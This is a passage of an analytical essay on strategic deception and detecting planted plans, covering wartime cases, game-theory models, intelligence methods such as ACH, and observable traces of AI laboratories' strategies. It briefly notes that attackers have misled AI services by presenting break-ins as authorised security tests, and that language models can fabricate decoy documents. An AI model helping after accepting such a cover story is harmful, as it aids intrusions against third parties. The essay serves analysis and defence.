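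Before the 2003 Iraq war, an Iraqi deception meant for Iran misled American leaders. According to McPherson, Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had hidden the destruction of his banned weapons so that Iran would not feel free to attack. American leaders already believed he had the weapons, so they found his hints easier to accept than Iraq's official denials, which were true. An AI laboratory that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could alarm a foreign government in the same way.

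### How often deception works

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often deception works, so Whaley tried to count. He searched histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for every major operation that opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, and found 68. He added 47 examples at the tactical level and 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception. One case came too late for most of his analysis. The other 167 divide like this:

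| | Target surprised | Target not surprised | Share surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 74 | 10 | 88% |
| Attacker did not use deception | 30 | 53 | 36% |

The gap is large, but neither percentage is a true rate. Whaley chose the 53 comparison cases himself and admits that operations without deception are badly under-represented. If he had included all of them, the share that achieved surprise would look much lower than 36 per cent, and the gap would be even larger.

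The 88 per cent figure is probably too high, because historians have less reason to write about a trick that nobody fell for. If 50 failed deceptions left no trace in Whaley's sources, the true figure would be 55 per cent. Whaley also explains in the 2007 reprint that, about halfway through his research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it biased his sample towards cases where the target was surprised.

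Repetition made Whaley's findings sound firmer than they were. The editor who introduced Davis and Grabo's paper wrote that deception was a main cause or significant factor in 82 per cent of strategic surprises. Whaley's book reports that deception was present in 82 per cent of strategic surprises (49 of 60), and he warns that his counts can't prove it caused them. *Deception Maxims* also relied heavily on Whaley's cases, so its agreement with him doesn't independently confirm his findings.

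Whaley's figures may explain why commanders keep trying to deceive. After he removed the most extreme tenth of cases, attackers who achieved surprise with deception inflicted 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 2.0 for surprise alone and 1.1 for neither. In the five cases where deception failed to produce surprise, the ratio was 1.3, so failure apparently did little harm. Deceivers also rarely needed perfect secrecy. Whaley found some specific warning in every case, so surprised commanders usually had the evidence and misread it.

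Whaley found fake documents in only 8 operations, compared with 49 that used feints and 44 that used dummy installations. The true number with fake documents is probably higher, because he finished before Britain and the United States opened most of their wartime deception files, and he describes his data on methods as poor. Even so, an analyst who only checks documents for forgery would miss most deception.

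### Why doesn't the target ignore the message?

In theory, an attacker's misleading hints about where it will land should not work, because the attacker and defender want opposite things, which makes the hints the least informative kind of cheap talk. Vincent Crawford, who helped create the standard model of cheap talk, addressed this puzzle in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), using the Normandy landings as his main example.

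In a version of his model with simple numbers, an undefended landing at Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, an undefended landing in Normandy is worth 1, and a landing at a defended place is worth nothing. Germany loses whatever the Allies gain, and it can defend only one place. Before landing, the Allies send a message, either "Calais" or "Normandy", and sending it doesn't change either side's payoffs.

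If both sides are fully rational and know it, Germany should ignore the message. Suppose hearing "Calais" made Germany even slightly more likely to defend Calais. The Allies would then always name the place they weren't going to attack, and Germany would do better to assume the opposite of what it heard. Once it did, the Allies would switch too. The only stable outcome is for Germany to ignore the message and defend Calais two-thirds of the time, which gives the Allies an average payoff of 0.67.

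Crawford then assumes that some players are "mortal" and follow simple rules. Mortal attackers always go for Calais, the better prize. Some say "Normandy" because they expect the defender to believe them, and others say "Calais" because they expect the defender to assume a lie. Mortal defenders either always believe the message or always assume the opposite. The other players, who are sophisticated, know how common each type is and choose their best response.

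Suppose 50 per cent of attackers say "Normandy" and land at Calais, 30 per cent say "Calais" and land there, and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Among defenders, 40 per cent believe the message, 10 per cent assume the opposite, and 50 per cent are sophisticated.

A sophisticated attacker says "Calais" and lands in Normandy. A sophisticated defender knows that three in five of the attackers who say "Calais" will land there. It would lose 1.2 on average (0.6 × 2) by leaving Calais open and 0.4 (0.4 × 1) by leaving Normandy open, so it defends Calais. It also defends Calais if it hears "Normandy", because only attackers bound for Calais say that. The sophisticated attacker therefore beats every defender except the 10 per cent who assume that attackers will do the opposite of what they say. It gains 0.9 on average, more than it could get from any other choice here or if all attackers and defenders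 were fully rational.

So the sophisticated defender loses to the sophisticated attacker even though it never trusted the message. It chose its defense based on the odds of facing each kind of attacker, and it does well against the whole population of attackers, losing only 0.2 on average. The attacker's false message is meant to fool the defenders who believe what they hear.

The model suggests that analysts should ask how sophisticated an author is likely to be, as well as whether the author has a reason to lie. In this example, defending Calais stops being the safe choice once sophisticated attackers are more than twice as common as attackers who say "Calais" and mean it. However, the model covers only one message and one battle, and nobody can measure these proportions for real armies or AI laboratories.

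### False files for intruders

Defenders of computer systems can also plant documents for intruders to steal. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, someone posted about nine gigabytes of files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign's digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, told the New York Times that his team had expected intruders and had filled fake accounts with false content to make them waste time working out what was real. He thought this had only slowed the intruders down.

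This kind of deception increases ambiguity, and it needed much less craftsmanship than Mincemeat because Mahjoubi only had to make readers doubt the whole collection, not believe a particular fake. He would not describe the false documents or say whether any were among the leaked files, so outsiders can't tell how much they mattered. Announcing that there were fakes would have cast doubt on embarrassing real files even if no fakes existed. French media also had other reasons to hold back, since election rules limited campaign coverage that weekend and the authorities had warned them not to publish the material.

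False files work best among real ones. Rowe, in *Counterplanning Deceptions to Foil Cyber-Attack Plans*, points out that intruders can easily recognise honeypots, which are decoy computers that do no real work, and that a machine in daily use is more likely to fool them. He warns that each additional lie makes the intruder more likely to notice the deception and leave. He thinks an intruder with enough time can check most false statements about computer systems. A false chemical formula is harder to check, because somebody may have to make the compound.

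In 2021, researchers at Dartmouth College led by V. S. Subrahmanian built WE-FORGE, a system that generates false versions of a real technical document to store beside it. It picks out the important concepts and finds replacements for them using word embeddings. These represent words as lists of numbers so that related words are close together. Each replacement has to be similar enough to the original to look plausible but different enough to make the document wrong. The program chooses the concepts and their replacements together, since an important concept may have no convincing substitute. Unlike an earlier version, WE-FORGE doesn't need experts to supply a map of the subject.

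The researchers tested it on computer science and chemistry documents by asking people who knew the subjects to pick out the real ones, and reported that the fakes deceived these readers. The readers had only the documents to go on, whereas a real thief might also have emails, file dates or help from an insider.

The benefit to the owner depends on how many fakes look real on a first reading. Suppose a company stores nine false formulas with the real one, and testing any of the ten costs a thief $50,000. A thief who can't tell them apart will need 5.5 tests on average to find the real one, at a cost of $275,000. If the thief can rule out six of the fakes by reading them, the average falls to 2.5 tests and $125,000.

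Language models have since made much more complete fakes possible. WE-FORGE changes selected concepts and leaves most of the text alone, so a thief who compares all ten versions can see which parts differ. A language model can write each version from scratch, along with the emails, minutes and test results that would surround a real document. *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić et al., 2023) applies the same ability to honeypots, using a language model to imitate a server and invent believable files and replies as the intruder types.

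The models also help thieves spot the fakes. A thief can have a model read thousands of stolen files and list the contradictions, and a model that invents hundreds of documents is likely to introduce some. The owner also has to stop its own staff from acting on the fakes, perhaps by keeping a private list of the real files, but that list then becomes the main target for thieves. Attackers have misstated their purpose to AI services too, for example by presenting a break-in as an authorised security test.

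The main change for anyone assessing a leaked roadmap is that supporting detail is now even weaker evidence that the roadmap is genuine. Montagu and Cholmondeley spent months inventing a convincing life for one dead man. In an afternoon, a laboratory could now fabricate a year of supporting emails for each of ten false roadmaps, though it would still have to get them to the rival government through a channel that government trusts.

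## How can a misleading plan be detected?

The surest way to detect a misleading plan is to find evidence that its author could not have arranged. Before looking for it, an analyst should separate two easily confused questions: whether the document is authentic, meaning its apparent author wrote it, and whether its content is true, meaning the author intends to do what it describes.

General Nye himself wrote the main letter in Operation Mincemeat, so it was authentic, but its content was false. Conversely, if an employee retypes a laboratory's real roadmap to remove marks that would identify the leaker, the new file is not authentic, but its content is true.

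*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a selection from a textbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, contrasts secrets, which somebody could discover, with mysteries such as the intentions of important people. An analyst could discover who wrote a file, but what a laboratory will do next year is closer to a mystery, and a single secret document rarely settles it.

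### The Mechelen papers

On 10 January 1940, a German pilot, Major Erich Hoenmanns, lost his way and crash-landed near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas in neutral Belgium. His passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, was carrying papers on a planned German attack on Belgium and the Netherlands. Reinberger tried twice to burn them, and both times Belgian soldiers saved what was left. The surviving fragments outlined the attack but gave no date.

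The Belgians at first doubted that the papers were genuine. By 11 January the king's military adviser, General Raoul Van Overstraeten, had judged them basically correct, because they agreed with a separate warning from Italy's foreign minister, who expected an attack around 15 January. The Belgians also tried to convince Reinberger that he had destroyed the papers, so that he would tell Germany its plan was safe. An interrogator's questions suggested to him that the fragments were unreadable. The Belgians then let the two airmen meet the German air and army attachés, and secretly recorded the conversation. Reinberger told the air attaché that he had burned the papers so badly that they were unreadable. His report also gave the Belgians evidence that the papers were genuine, because if he had delivered false papers on purpose, he would more probably have said that the Belgians could read them.

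The recording was good evidence because Reinberger presumably thought no Belgian was listening, but it could only show what he believed. A deceiver can give false papers to a courier who thinks they are real, and such a courier would have told the attaché the same thing. That kind of deception was unlikely here, because Hoenmanns had offered Reinberger the flight over a drink the evening before, and a planner would hardly rely on a pilot getting lost over Belgium.

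The papers were authentic, and Hitler had adopted the plan, with the attack due on 17 January, but the Belgian forecast still failed. On 13 January the Belgian army warned its commanders that an attack the next morning was "quasi-certain", and no attack came. Germany delayed for a few days, then postponed the attack indefinitely when snow blocked the roads. When it finally attacked on 10 May, its main thrust came further south, through the Ardennes, and the advance into central Belgium was a diversion.

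Historians disagree about whether the capture caused this change. In the traditional account, Hitler told General Alfred Jodl that the operation needed a new basis to restore secrecy and surprise. In February he argued for attacking towards Sedan, saying the lost papers had convinced the Allies that Germany only wanted the Dutch and Belgian coasts. Karl-Heinz Frieser and others reply that Hitler had doubted the original plan from the start, that the weather explains the postponement, and that the revised orders of 30 January were much like the old ones. They think the plan changed because General Erich von Manstein's friends told Hitler about his ideas for a southern attack, which Manstein had been promoting for months. The orders of 30 January are hard to reconcile with the traditional account, though Hitler's remark in February suggests that the capture at least helped Manstein's case.

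Either way, Germany had adopted this plan and later changed it, and no test of the papers in January could have ruled out such a change. HistoryNet criticises the French high command for failing to adapt its own war plans after the affair. The French also responded to the papers by marching troops to the Belgian border, which showed Germany where they would go if it attacked. An analyst who has captured a plan should assume that the other side is watching for a reaction.

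### Provenance and file forensics

Checks on a document usually start with its provenance, the record of who has held it. The rival government's officials would ask how the source got access to the leaked roadmap, why it appeared now and who could have altered it before it reached them.

The officials would then examine the roadmap file. Digital documents carry metadata, such as the author's name, the date of creation and the software version. If that software came out after the supposed date, somebody has forged or altered the file. Metadata with no such inconsistency is much weaker evidence, because anyone can edit it. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. Many mail servers add one to each message they send, and changing a single character of the message or its attachments makes the signature invalid. If the roadmap was attached to a signed email, the officials could be fairly sure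 that the laboratory's server had sent that exact file.

Comparing a document with others helps to authenticate it only if the others have a separate origin. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had matched them to samples attributed to Hitler, but Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also forged some of those samples. Government scientists then found that the diaries' paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. Similarly, if the officials compare the roadmap's style with that of three memos from the same leaker, a match shows only that the four documents have a common source.

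These checks are better at exposing an outside forger than at confirming a plan, because a laboratory that plants a misleading file of its own will pass them all.

### Four checklists

The next checks concern the possible deceiver. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, a guide for general readers, credits Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, with four checklists that American analysts know by their acronyms. For the roadmap, they would lead to questions like these:

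| Checklist | Subject | Questions about the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| MOM | Motive, opportunity and means | Would the laboratory gain if the government relaxed? Does it have a channel to the government, and a way to see whether the story is working? What would it lose if the trick came out? |
| POP | Past opposition practices | Has the laboratory misled competitors or regulators before, and did it use leaks to do so? |
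| MOSES | Manipulability of sources | Did the source see the roadmap at work or receive it from somebody else? Could the laboratory be controlling the source? |
| EVE | Evaluation of evidence | Do independent sources agree with the roadmap? Is anything missing that should be there if it is true? |

Motive is usually the least informative of these subjects, because nearly every competitor would gain something by misleading its rivals. Past practice can also mislead, as the Soviet exercise announcements of 1968 did. Questions about the source and the missing evidence are more useful because the deceiver has less control over the answers. In Operation Mincemeat, German analysts had no independent source on Major Martin, and noting that gap might have made them more careful.

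The checklists do not tell an analyst how to combine the answers. Five worrying answers might all follow from one fact, such as the source being a former employee of the laboratory. Stech and Elsässer (2004) also distinguish between local and global deception. A paid informant who invents one page to earn more money is deceiving locally, while a laboratory that arranges documents, rumours and public statements around one story is deceiving globally. They point out that a single report may look the same in both cases. Over time, though, local lies tend to clash with other evidence, whereas a global deception produces a consistent pattern across many channels.

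### Tests that provoke a response

Analysts can also take an action themselves and watch how the other side reacts. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii were reading parts of Japanese naval messages about an attack on a place that Japan called "AF". They thought AF was Midway, an island with an American base, but some officers in Washington disagreed. The codebreakers sent instructions to Midway by undersea cable, which Japan could not intercept, telling the garrison to report by radio, in plain English, that its water-distilling plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they decrypted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

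The test took little effort, and it gave a clear answer because Japan had no reason to report a water shortage at any other place. But it showed only which place AF was. If Japan had known that the Americans were reading its messages and had been inventing an attack, it could still have passed on the water report. The test was also risky. Stech and Elsässer list the water message among the clues that might have alerted Japan to an American deception. A garrison that broadcasts its own weakness uncoded should look odd, and a suspicious Japanese officer might have worked out why it did.

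R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, advised analysts to use experiments to make an enemy reveal more. Stech and Elsässer suggest one that Japan could have tried in May 1942, when American radio operators were sending false messages to make Japan believe the American aircraft carriers were still in the South Pacific. If Japan had pretended to advance on Australia or New Guinea, the carriers' failure to appear might have exposed the deception.

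The government could test whether the leaked roadmap was planted by letting the leaker hear that officials doubt a particular page, choosing one they don't care about. If a memo settling exactly that doubt arrives two weeks later, somebody may be adjusting the story to suit its readers. But an honest leaker who wants the government to believe the truth might also look for such a memo. If officials think the memo would turn up half the time with a planted roadmap and a tenth of the time with a genuine one, its arrival multiplies the odds of a plant by five.

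### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for weighing all this evidence together is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999, after a career in which he had seen analysts settle on one explanation and collect support for it. ACH has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, including deception.
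2. List the evidence and assumptions that bear on them, along with any evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across one row at a time, score how well the item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove the items that fit every hypothesis about equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses, preferring the one with the least evidence against it.
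6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

In the usual version, scores run from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores, because evidence that fits one hypothesis often fits the others too.

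The matrix below is for the roadmap and uses invented evidence. It leaves out the possibility that the laboratory has adopted the plan and will later change it, because today's evidence would score the same for that possibility as for "adopted".

| Evidence | Adopted | Unadopted | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff wrote the file on the date it bears | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The source took it straight to the government's embassy, not to a journalist | −1 | −1 | 2 |
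| The laboratory has withdrawn job advertisements for training engineers | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Several researchers have resigned over losing their chips | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| The laboratory has ordered networking equipment for a larger training cluster | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−3** | **−4** | **−1** |

The resignations count only slightly against "planted", since the laboratory might have let its own researchers believe the false story. The forensic result is removed at step 4. An analyst who left out deception would conclude, by a score of −3 to −4, that the laboratory had adopted the plan, but "planted" wins easily once it has a column.

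At step 6, the analyst would notice that the result depends heavily on the order for networking equipment. If the laboratory placed that order before it wrote the roadmap and can't cancel it, the order no longer favours any hypothesis, and "adopted" and "planted" tie at −1. The analyst would therefore next find out when the order was placed.

A weakness of the method is that counting only inconsistencies favours hypotheses that rule out very little, such as deception. A competent deceiver arranges evidence to fit the false story, and a suspicious analyst can explain almost anything else as part of the trick, so the "planted" column of the matrix rarely gets many negative scores.

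### A Bayesian version

Stech and Elsässer worried about the opposite error. They thought ACH could make analysts easier to deceive, because it does not warn them about the mistake in the krypton example. In their version, ACH-CD (for counter-deception), analysts estimate both likelihoods for each item, and a computer combines these with a prior for each hypothesis.

This also reduces the built-in advantage of "planted". Suppose the officials start with a probability of 0.10 that the laboratory has planted the roadmap, and put these chances on the four remaining items:

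| | Adopted | Unadopted | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Source goes to the embassy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Job advertisements withdrawn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Researchers resign | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Equipment ordered | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Posterior** | **0.53** | **0.09** | **0.38** |

If the items are independent under each hypothesis, "adopted" is the most probable, although the same evidence put "planted" first in the matrix. The difference comes from the prior. With equal priors, "planted" would be the most probable, at 0.73, and it becomes more probable than "adopted" once its prior rises above about 0.14. So the officials need to debate how often laboratories plant documents, which they could ignore when using the matrix.

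Stech and Elsässer tried their method on the evidence that the Japanese navy had before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to invade the island and destroy the American carriers when they sailed out to retake it. But the Americans had worked out most of the plan, were waiting, and sank four Japanese carriers. Japanese officers had raised the possibility of an ambush during exercises, but they considered the hypotheses one at a time instead of testing them together against all the evidence.

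Even a simple count might have given them pause. When Stech and Elsässer applied ordinary ACH, nine items favoured the response Japan expected and nine opposed it, while ten favoured an ambush and seven opposed it. Their Bayesian model gave a much stronger result:

| What the American fleet would do | Prior | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then sail to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
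| Be surprised and not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Expect the attack and lie in wait | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Something else | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Japan kept hearing radio traffic from American carriers in the South Pacific but sighted none there after 17 May, and this absence was some of the most telling evidence. Meanwhile, scouts from Midway had begun searching out to 700 miles instead of 500. In a smaller model that included only such signs of deception, the probability of an ambush rose from 9 per cent to over 85 per cent.

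These figures are less impressive than they look, because Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities 62 years after the battle. For the probability of an ambush to rise from 9 to 98 per cent while that of the expected response falls from 70 to under 2, the evidence has to be more than 380 times as likely under an ambush as under the expected response. A Japanese officer in 1942, after six months of victories, is unlikely to have chosen inputs that strong. The exercise does show that Japan had enough information to doubt its plan, and that a method that forced officers to consider all of it together could have helped.

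### How well do the methods work?

The US government's handbook for analysts describes analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as highly effective for handling large amounts of data, but it cites no evidence for this. Experiments have given the claim little support.

The most detailed study involved 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just taken a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They read about a man from a region with four tribes and had to judge which tribe he belonged to. They were given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most probable tribe was the Conda, at 46 per cent.

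*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities than those using ACH, but the ACH group was better at judging which characteristics were useful. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) then examined the analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts. Only 3 ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained analysts. ACH has no step for base rates, so analysts who followed it may have stopped thinking about them.

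Training did improve some habits. Of the 25 ACH users, 15 checked how far their answer depended on particular items, while only one untrained analyst did. But only 5 ACH users ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and one applied the scoring rule consistently.

Most of them broke the rule about inconsistent evidence, which may have been for the best. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has one item mildly in its favour and one mildly against. In this example, from Mandel and colleagues, ACH prefers B because it weighs only the evidence against each hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single observation is unlikely to refute "this laboratory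 will stop large training runs" in the way that one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

Other experiments had similar results. In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it did not reduce people's tendency to favour their existing view or the influence of the order in which they read the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to the problem of a doubtful leak, and ACH users again did no better. Dhami and colleagues review a 2008 study of 24 participants in which ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with.

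Defenders of ACH can reasonably reply that it makes analysts consider explanations they would otherwise miss. The tribe experiment could not test this, because the instructions named all four tribes and nearly everyone listed them. The analysts were also inexperienced, with an average of 14 months in the job, and had little practice with ACH. A finished matrix also lets a colleague see which judgement to challenge, a benefit that a test of accuracy doesn't measure. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), who developed a more mathematical version of ACH, think it foolhardy to rely on unaided human judgement when an opponent may have suppressed or manipulated the evidence.

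None of these replies is evidence that ACH makes conclusions more accurate. But the tribe experiment didn't test ACH against deception, because the man had taken a truth serum and the analysts knew that his answers were accurate. It is probably sensible to use the matrix to list hypotheses and find the evidence that separates them, but to estimate probabilities another way. Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of arithmetic, for example by making them add up to one, and then averaging them across analysts.

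An official's impression of whether a leaker is lying is weak evidence. In a 2006 review of more than 200 studies, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truths correctly about 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. People in the studies recognised 47 per cent of lies but also took 39 per cent of true statements for lies. An official's feeling that the leaker is lying therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, enough to raise a 20 per cent suspicion to 23 per cent. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, describes tools that interviewers use to improve on this by observing behaviour or analysing speech. Speakers at a 2009 National Academies workshop presented several behavioural techniques for intelligence work, including some for detecting deception, but nobody had carefully evaluated any of them in the field. The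 Belgians in 1940 had a recording of what Reinberger told his own side, which was better evidence than his manner.

### The cost of too much suspicion

McPherson quotes Heuer's advice that analysts should not reject the possibility of deception until they have disproved it or at least searched systematically and found no evidence. This is a good reason to keep the hypothesis "planted" in the matrix. But it is risky to use the advice to decide what to believe, because an analyst can hardly ever disprove a deception that is supposed to leave no trace.

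An analyst who treats every captured plan as planted will never be fooled by a false one, but will also dismiss every genuine one. Even a fairly good test can lead analysts to dismiss some genuine plans. Suppose 10 of every 100 captured plans are planted, and a checklist flags 8 of those 10 but also 27 (30 per cent) of the 90 genuine ones. If analysts discard all 35 flagged plans, more than three-quarters of what they discard will be genuine.

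Suspicion can also lead people to disregard genuine plans, as Germany did within months of believing the Mincemeat letters. From October 1943, Elyesa Bazna, a valet to the British ambassador in Turkey, photographed the ambassador's secret papers and sold them to German intelligence, which gave him the code name Cicero. The papers were genuine, but they seemed too good to be true, and the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, suspected a British trick. Germany made little use of them. The Israeli officers who dismissed Jericho Wall did so because they thought it was unrealistic, not because they suspected a trick.

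How much suspicion is reasonable depends on the harm that would follow from believing a misleading plan or dismissing a genuine one. Suppose a security service is 90 per cent sure that a captured plan to attack a data centre is a plant. If a successful attack would do $100 million of damage, and a genuine plan would succeed against an unguarded site, the expected loss from leaving the site unguarded is still $10 million. Spending $2 million on guards would be worthwhile. However, the service should hire new guards rather than move them from another site, in case the group planted the plan to draw them away.

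## Which actions can confirm or contradict a stated plan?

The best actions for checking a stated plan are those that follow from the author's real strategy and are hard to fake or hide. An AI developer has to buy chips, find electricity and employ people, and all three leave traces. These traces are better evidence of what the developer will be able to do next year than of what its computers are doing this week.

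### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided what observers interpret into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a diplomatic note or a press release, whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and audience. A dishonest actor can send one as easily as an honest actor can. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to what the actor can or will do. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes indices as hard to fake, either because faking them would require too great a sacrifice or because they are too integral to an actor's basic make-up.

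The leaked roadmap is a signal, but the laboratory's electricity use is an index, because chips that are training a model use electricity and give off heat whether or not the laboratory wants anyone to notice. An index doesn't have to involve a sacrifice, as a costly signal does.

Jervis warned that an actor who knows which indices observers rely on has a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a laboratory that has given up large training runs would withdraw its job advertisements for training engineers with probability 0.6, and one that is secretly continuing would do so with probability 0.1. The withdrawal then multiplies the odds that the laboratory has really stopped by six. But suppose the continuing laboratory learns that a foreign government is watching its advertisements, and there is now an even chance that it withdraws any it would otherwise have left up. Its probability of withdrawing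 them rises to 0.55, and the withdrawal becomes almost worthless as evidence. The government should therefore keep its list of indices secret and favour those that are hard to manipulate.

It also often costs a laboratory less to look weaker than it is than to look stronger, because it only has to hide what it has rather than build or buy something. Since the laboratory claims in its roadmap to be doing less, the rival government needs traces that are hard to hide.

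### Seven traces of an AI strategy

| Trace | What it shows | When outsiders see it | How a developer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing it can do | Months later, in accounts and sales records | Buy through intermediaries, or rent |
| Data-centre construction | Capacity a year or more ahead | Once building starts | Use ordinary industrial buildings |
| Power contracts | Capacity it expects to need | When somebody announces or files the contract | Generate its own power |
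| Hiring | Skills it expects to need | Within weeks, from advertisements | Recruit privately |
| A halt in publications | Results it no longer wants to share | After months, because gaps take time to notice | Keep publishing minor work |
| Outside evaluators' access | What its computers and staff are doing | Weeks or months after a visit | Narrow the visit, or remove findings |
| Employees' disclosures | Decisions and the reasons for them | Unpredictably, often afterwards | Tell fewer people |

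*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. But these counts do not show whether an owner is using its chips to train a model or to serve customers.

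For *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI also estimated each data centre's power capacity from the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite and aerial images. TechSpot reports that the estimates can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the cooling fans turn. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch had identified held only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, partly because Epoch was looking only for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its results harder for others to reproduce.

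These sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so a government that watches them has plenty of warning of an expansion. Permits and announced opening dates are less reliable evidence than construction. SynMax claims in *How accurate is our data center forecasting* that developers file permits for projects they never start and announce opening dates that slip by years. SynMax benefits from this claim because it sells forecasts based on satellite images, but a permit application is easier to abandon than a half-finished building.

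A power contract can appear earlier still. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of a nuclear plant in Illinois, about 1,100 megawatts (MW), for 20 years from mid-2027. This showed two years ahead that Meta expected to need much more electricity. But the plant was already supplying the regional grid, so the contract did not show where Meta would do its computing or what kind of computing it would do.

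Hiring can temporarily conflict with other evidence of a company's plans. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division after recruiting more than 50 researchers and engineers. Meta called this basic organisational planning. An analyst who saw only the freeze might have concluded that the company was losing interest in AI, but its power contracts and capital spending suggested the opposite.

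In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence from an AI laboratory would be harder to interpret, because companies also withhold results from competitors. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months for commercial reasons.

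Evaluators can see much more, because they may get access to code and staff. Before OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges about embedded evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

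Employees can disclose things that outsiders didn't think to ask about, but they tend to do so late. OpenAI promised Jan Leike's team a fifth of the computing power the company had, and it was ten months before he complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

### Why GPT-5 would have misled an observer

Someone who knew the size of every training run could still have misread OpenAI's strategy in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than the one before it, and each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the last.

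Developers first pre-train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and work through problems. For most models, pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computing power as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

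OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the computing power for experiments, with Anthropic already ahead in coding. So OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

A developer's spending on computing for research can show ambition that the size of its final training run doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Judged by the final run alone, OpenAI would have seemed to be retreating, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power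 in 2024 went to experiments, so the final run was a small part of its effort. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5. These figures are uncertain because they rest partly on press reports of OpenAI's projections.

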